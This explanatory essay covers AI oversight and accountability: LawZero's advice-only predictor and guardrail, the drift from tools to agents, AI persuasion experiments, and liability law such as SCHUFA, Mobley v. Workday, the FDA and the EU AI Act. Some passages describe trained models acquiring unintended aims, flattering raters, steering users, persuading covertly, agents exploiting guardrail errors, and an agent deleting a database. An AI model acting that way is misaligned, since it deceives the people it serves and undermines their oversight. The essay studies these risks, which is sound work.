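A language model that imitated doctors' letters would simply write "pneumonia". For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as possible causes of a fever. The predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over them.

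When the predictor works as a guardrail, it estimates the probability of a specified harm, H, if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people choose. With α set at 1, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the risk of a death from 0.1% to 0.3%, a difference of 1.10. But it would allow one that raised the risk from 30% to 50%, a difference of 0.85. Log-odds are sensitive to small risks that multiply, so a hospital would probably want a limit on the absolute increase as well.

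The rule also assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice. It is often cautious to withhold an answer about explosives, but a patient with a serious infection can die if nobody orders her drug. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that such cases need separate analysis and that an agent would need a safe default action.

LawZero published this safety case in July 2026 and later that month announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026). In September it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The money will pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the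 guardrail.

The safety case describes what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also leaves the main experimental tests for future work.

### The pressure to build agents

Even if an advice-only AI were safe, people might prefer one that takes actions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that tool AIs will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents.

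In a hospital, an agent can be more efficient than an advice-only model because it doesn't need a doctor to review each order. If a model recommends 1,000 orders a day and a doctor spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take more than eight hours. An agent could place the orders in minutes. An agent can also be more intelligent because it can choose what to learn next. If either of two infections could explain a patient's symptoms, an agent can order the blood test that distinguishes them, while an advice-only model has to wait for somebody to order it.

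Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help design experiments without being an agent. For example, it could estimate how much each possible test would reduce its uncertainty, and people could run the most informative one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* goes further by allowing the software around the predictor to search databases and run programs, so that the predictor can use the results in its answers.

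This answers much of the objection about learning, but not the one about efficiency. A hospital that wants orders placed overnight without a doctor still needs a system that can place them. So far, developers and users have favoured agents. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that tools should be the "default picture" of how human-level AI would work, but by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were focusing on agents that can do almost any task. Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let it work without approving each action, which suggests that users have accepted this shift.

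An advice-only limit is therefore unlikely to last if each developer can decide whether to keep it. A developer that kept it would make its own product safer but could not control its competitors' agents. The guardrail is the more practical part of Bengio's proposal in this respect, because it would be useful even if agents were common, as long as the people running them agreed to install it.

### From predictor to agent in a few lines of software

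Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in the last step, where the tool displays the chosen action and the agent executes it. A programmer can replace that step. In the hospital, a short program could list the available drugs, use the model to predict the patient's chance of recovery with each one, and order the drug with the highest predicted chance. If the program repeated this after every blood test, the hospital would have an agent, even though the model still only made predictions.

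LawZero's paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. In LawZero's own design, as *AI Safety* (2026) describes it, an external program receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. People can read that program to see what goal it pursues, which they can't do when the goal is in a neural network's weights. The guardrail can also check each action before it happens.

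Acting on the best of many predictions is riskier than reading one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible treatment plans that would each cure 70% of patients, and the model's estimates are randomly too high or too low, typically by about five percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be around 86%. A program that searches for the most promising plan will tend to choose the one the model overestimates most.

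The same thing can happen with a guardrail. If an agent proposes 1,000 plans and carries out one that the guardrail allows, that plan may be safe, or the guardrail may have underestimated its danger. The more plans the agent tries, the more likely it is to find such a mistake, even without looking for one. A perfect predictor wouldn't have this problem, but real predictors make errors. The safety case does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a subject of current research.

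### Aims that nobody chose

Karnofsky's argument relied on tools such as Google Maps having no goals. This is less clearly true of a modern language model, even one that can only produce text. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes two ways in which training can produce goals that nobody specified. Models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals, so they may pick up the same goal-seeking patterns. Then reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and for a chatbot the reward often depends on human approval.

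Both stages can shape a model that only gives advice. If doctors rate its answers, it may learn that they like answers that agree with their first guess. A more capable system might have subtler options. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that an oracle could steer its users towards easy questions or make the world easier to predict, as the newspaper did by announcing that a bank run was certain.

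Scientist AI is a response to this objection. Contextualisation should make the predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. A dangerous predictor could still arise by chance, so *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* tries to limit how likely that is. It counts a predictor as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. It then proves that, at any point in training,

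probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Untrained predictors with random settings can be sorted into groups with about the same overall error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

The safety case depends on whether C and R are small. To explain why R might be small, the paper imagines a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction to let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 risky messages each. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

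The paper gives this figure only to indicate scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. The mistakes could easily share a cause. If a guardrail wrongly rated encouraging users to withdraw from their friends as harmless, it might approve all 10,000 messages for that reason. Nobody can directly calculate C or R for a real system. Tests could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small enough. The paper also says that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which its explanations would not reveal.

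If the argument is correct, it rules out one danger, a predictor with hidden aims. It does not address unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse, and LawZero says it is "not an absolute guarantee".

### Advice acts through its reader

A system without tools can still affect the world by changing what people do, and the size of its effect depends partly on how persuasive it is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with several groups of people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far their opinions moved compared with those of participants who chatted about something non-political.

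| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

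Much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). An advice-only system could be limited in the same way, though it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion.

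In these conversations, the AI had instructions to persuade, and participants were paid to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks, and then divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

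Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert persuasion was equivalent to a shift of about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation to a shift of about 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

One reason for the small covert effect is that people seldom discussed topics that let the chatbot bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never had such a conversation. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it averaged only about 0.057 standard deviations among them,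 less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot was also limited to one passing mention of basic income per conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which users and regulators would be more likely to notice. This is reassuring about a chatbot that tries to slip politics into a conversation about holiday plans, but less so about an adviser, because people who want advice bring up the subject themselves. When a doctor asks whether to start antibiotics, for example, the model can try to influence the decision without changing the subject.

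Another part of the same study is closer to her situation. Before the eight weeks began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and some of the difference remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but a slanted answer seems to matter more when people are deliberately discussing the subject.

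A predictor with no aims would have no reason to slant its answers, but it could still be wrong. People follow wrong advice even when nothing is trying to persuade them, as the students with the flying aid did. A hospital could limit the model's output to a number, such as "12%", which would leave it little room to persuade. But the doctor would then have no reasoning to check, and weak reasoning can alert her to a wrong number.

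## Who answers for the result

If an AI system only displays a score, such as "12%", on a patient's chart, the doctor decides what to do and will probably have to answer for the decision. If the system recommends or orders treatment, it is less clear who should answer for a mistake. It helps to distinguish between causing an outcome, being able to prevent it, and being liable for it, which means that a court can punish someone or make them pay.

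Suppose the hospital's agent orders penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. The doctor clicks "allow", and the patient has a severe reaction. The agent's developers, the hospital and the doctor all contributed to the reaction. The doctor could have prevented it by opening the allergy list. The hospital could have put the list in the approval prompt, and the pharmacy's software supplier could have blocked any order that conflicts with the list. A court might still hold only the doctor liable, because her name is on the approval.

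Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, similarly distinguish *role responsibility*, a duty that comes with a job, such as checking drug orders, from *causal responsibility*, a person's actual influence on the outcome. A doctor can have role responsibility without much causal responsibility if the hospital tells her to check every order but doesn't give her the information or authority to do it properly.

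### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer also propose a way to measure causal responsibility. Let Y be the machine's output and Z the final choice. The person's share is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which equals 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final choice before anyone knows the machine's output, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty that the machine's output doesn't remove.

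Suppose a system recommends treatment for half of patients and waiting for the other half, and a doctor follows both kinds of advice equally often.

| How often the doctor follows the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The measure reflects how far a doctor's choices vary independently of the system's output, but not whether those choices are good. A doctor who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, while one who examined every patient carefully and always agreed with the system would have a share of 0%, even if she would have made the same choices without it.

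Douer and Meyer applied it to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a person makes the final decision. In their main example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the person and the machine look at unrelated evidence. d′ measures the ability to tell targets from other objects, as the gap between the average readings for the two groups in standard deviations.

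| Machine's d′ compared with the person's | Person's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Nearly 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

Under the model's assumptions, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92. If a doctor with a d′ of 1 worked with a system with a d′ of 2, her share would be about 20%, even though she made every final decision.

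The person's share falls because a rational person relies more on a machine that is better than they are. It rises again if the machine is set to weigh mistakes very differently from how the person does. With a machine three times as good, the share went from under 10% to 40–50% when the person's threshold for acting was more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. Likewise, a doctor who thought the hospital had badly misjudged the harm of needless antibiotics would override good advice more often.

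The person's share of responsibility was the same whether the weapon waited for approval or went ahead unless the person stopped it. But the model does not account for time, which matters a great deal when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. It also assumes that people know exactly how good the machine is and make the best use of its output. Someone with automation bias would have an even smaller share than the table shows.

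### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. Douer and Meyer apply the term to people whom designers keep in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when those people may be unable to do so.

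An approval prompt can easily have this effect. In the experiment with office agents, people who saw an ordinary prompt stopped 45% of unsafe actions. If a doctor did equally well with 20 wrong drug orders, she would stop 9 and approve 11. An investigator who looked only at the 11 orders that reached patients would see that she had approved every one, but not how many prompts she had answered that day.

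A small share doesn't always excuse someone, though. A doctor who follows 99% of an agent's orders has a share of about 8%, but she could easily have prevented the harm if the allergy was in plain view on the prompt. Her blame depends more on whether she had the information, time and authority to stop that particular order, and a realistic chance of noticing the mistake. The share is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't show this. It is more useful to a hospital that wants to know, before anything goes wrong, whether its doctors have any real influence.

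Recommendations can also shift blame away from the person who decides, as Albright suggests happened with Kentucky's judges.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this right can cover scores, even when someone else decides what to do with them.

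A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%. Citing trade secrecy, it would not tell her how it weighed the information behind the score, and it argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The judgment, reprinted with Noguera's *Introductory Note*, sets out three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. For the third condition, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. It concluded that a score is itself an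 automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. EU law allows an automated decision if a contract requires it, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

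Hirsch (2024), in *The credit scoring company must inform the persons concerned*, finds the reasoning unconvincing. The bank is free to lend to someone with a low score, so if it follows the score blindly, the bank has made the automated decision. It can't excuse itself by saying it lacks the information, because its contract with SCHUFA could require SCHUFA to supply it. This is a good objection to the argument about a gap, but it depends on each bank having enough bargaining power to get information that SCHUFA regards as a trade secret.

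Verfassungsblog welcomes the result but points out a practical problem. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it automatically but not at a bank that treats it as one factor among many, yet the agency has to provide some of the required information before it knows how its customers will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision.

Douer and Meyer's measure captures something close to "draws strongly". If half of all applicants had low scores, and a bank refused 98% of them and lent to 98% of the rest, the bank's share would be 14%. Neither test shows why the bank follows the score. The bank might be careless, or its staff might review each file and nearly always agree with the score.

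### Software that recommends job applicants

American courts are considering a similar question about recommendations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

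American employment law applies to employers and their "agents", a legal term for anyone to whom an employer delegates part of its work. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of *disparate impact*, in which a practice puts a group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it.

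In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) traces the ruling to the difference between applying an employer's criteria and taking part in its decision. Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others by itself.

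Recommendations that a recruiter reviews are harder to classify. Chang argues that the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its software, because the recommendation then has the same weight as an automatic rejection, but not if recruiters treat the recommendation as one input among several. By the same reasoning, Chang would not treat someone who publishes an open model as the agent of an employer who downloads it, since the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

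The test would be hard to apply with override rates alone. A recruiter and a program that both look for a nursing licence will reject many of the same people, just as the Spanish family doctors made some of the AI assistant's mistakes without seeing its suggestions. An employer could find out how much a recommendation matters by hiding it from recruiters for a random sample of applicants and comparing the results.

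An agent in the legal sense normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer can't see how Workday's software ranks applicants. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract.

Mobley filed the case in 2023, and it is still at an early stage. In May 2025, Lin found that the age claim met the low bar for going ahead as a collective action (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026, she let claims under California law and a disability claim proceed (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). In July, she refused to let Workday appeal her ruling on the age claim early (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

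On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that the court would have to decide job by job whether it acted as an agent. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. Comparing rejection rates between the two groups of employers would be more informative.

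The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

### Advice to doctors in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US federal law, excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decisions and let her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that ordered drugs without a doctor's review would not qualify.

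*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies these four criteria. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual.

The revised guidance is less strict about risk scores. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't exempt all of them but lists several for which the FDA intends to use *enforcement discretion*. This means the agency doesn't plan to enforce its device rules even though they may apply. One example is software that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information.

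The FDA also used to expect exempt software to offer a choice of options, but it now intends to use enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge when only one option is appropriate. The old preference for lists was not clearly safer. In the experiment with American radiologists, those who saw a ranked list followed a wrong diagnosis far more often than those who saw a single diagnosis.

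Urgent uses remain largely outside the exemption. The previous guidance excluded support for time-critical decisions because it didn't count such support as a recommendation. The new version mostly excludes it because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical. A prediction that a patient will develop a serious infection within two days could well count, but the developers of the hospital's model couldn't be sure.

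Unlike the SCHUFA ruling, the FDA's approach depends on what the software is for and whether a doctor can check its reasoning, not on how often doctors follow its advice. Software could qualify for the exemption even if doctors accepted nearly all its advice without checking it. The exemption determines only whether the FDA regulates the software as a device, so an injured patient could still sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer.

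### The EU AI Act

The AI Act lists types of output (predictions, content, recommendations and decisions) in its definition of AI, but the list doesn't create separate duties for each type. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use, such as in hiring, credit scoring and the work of courts.

The type of output matters indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3). A system in one of the listed high-risk areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or perform a preparatory task. Software that translates job applications before a recruiter reads them could qualify.

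A system does not qualify for the AI Act's exemption from high-risk status if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as health, finances or performance at work. A score that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter later reads every application. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice refused to treat a score as merely preparatory if lenders draw strongly on it. The AI Act reaches a similar result without requiring proof of how much weight the reader gives the score.

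Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a person's decision. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

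Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's participants still followed 43% of wrong instructions after training on exactly these errors. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could have a working stop button and trained staff without knowing whether its doctors notice bad advice.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The hospital's model would probably fall into the second group, as a medical device.

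### Compensation and agents' actions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives an injured patient a claim for compensation, which the AI Act does not. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

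The Directive also gives some protection against moral crumple zones. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective agent ordered penicillin for an allergic patient, the manufacturer couldn't pay her less because a doctor had clicked "allow". National law might still let it recover part of the money from the hospital.

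The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped the woman the bank turned down or someone in Mobley's position. Its recitals state that information is not a product. This leaves some doubt about whether the Directive covers harm from a chatbot's wrong medical advice, because a court could treat the advice as either a defect in the software or mere information.

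In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has applied since 1 January 2026. It isn't limited to agents, but it matters most for those that act without approval, because nobody may have chosen the particular action. For example, a hospital whose agent cancelled a patient's blood thinner could not defend itself by saying that no member of staff had told the agent to do so.

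Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The rule therefore prevents everyone from blaming the machine but doesn't divide responsibility between the developer and the hospital. Connecticut adopted a narrower rule that took effect on 1 October 2026. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), it prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

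### What incident records leave out

Knowing how often somebody reviewed an AI output before it did damage would help to judge how well people prevent harm, but the largest recent analysis of incidents doesn't count this. That analysis, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), covers 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases. It classifies each one by the kind of risk, who suffered the harm, where the harm arose and which organisation provided or used the system. In about a quarter of the incidents it analyses in depth, the harm arose in people's interaction with the system, but this category doesn't show whether a person could have stopped it.

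The databases rely on media coverage, so they miss incidents that nobody reported and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with financial filings. A wrong drug order that a pharmacist cancels is unlikely to make the news.

Even a complete list of harmful incidents would leave out the errors that people caught, so human review would appear to have failed every time. To measure how well review works, a hospital would have to record the orders its doctors stop as well as those that cause harm.

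Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident involving it. Companies had done so in 58% of cases when they only provided the AI system, but in 24% when they only used somebody else's. Across all companies, the filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it, but they can't be sure because they couldn't see what the incidents cost the companies.
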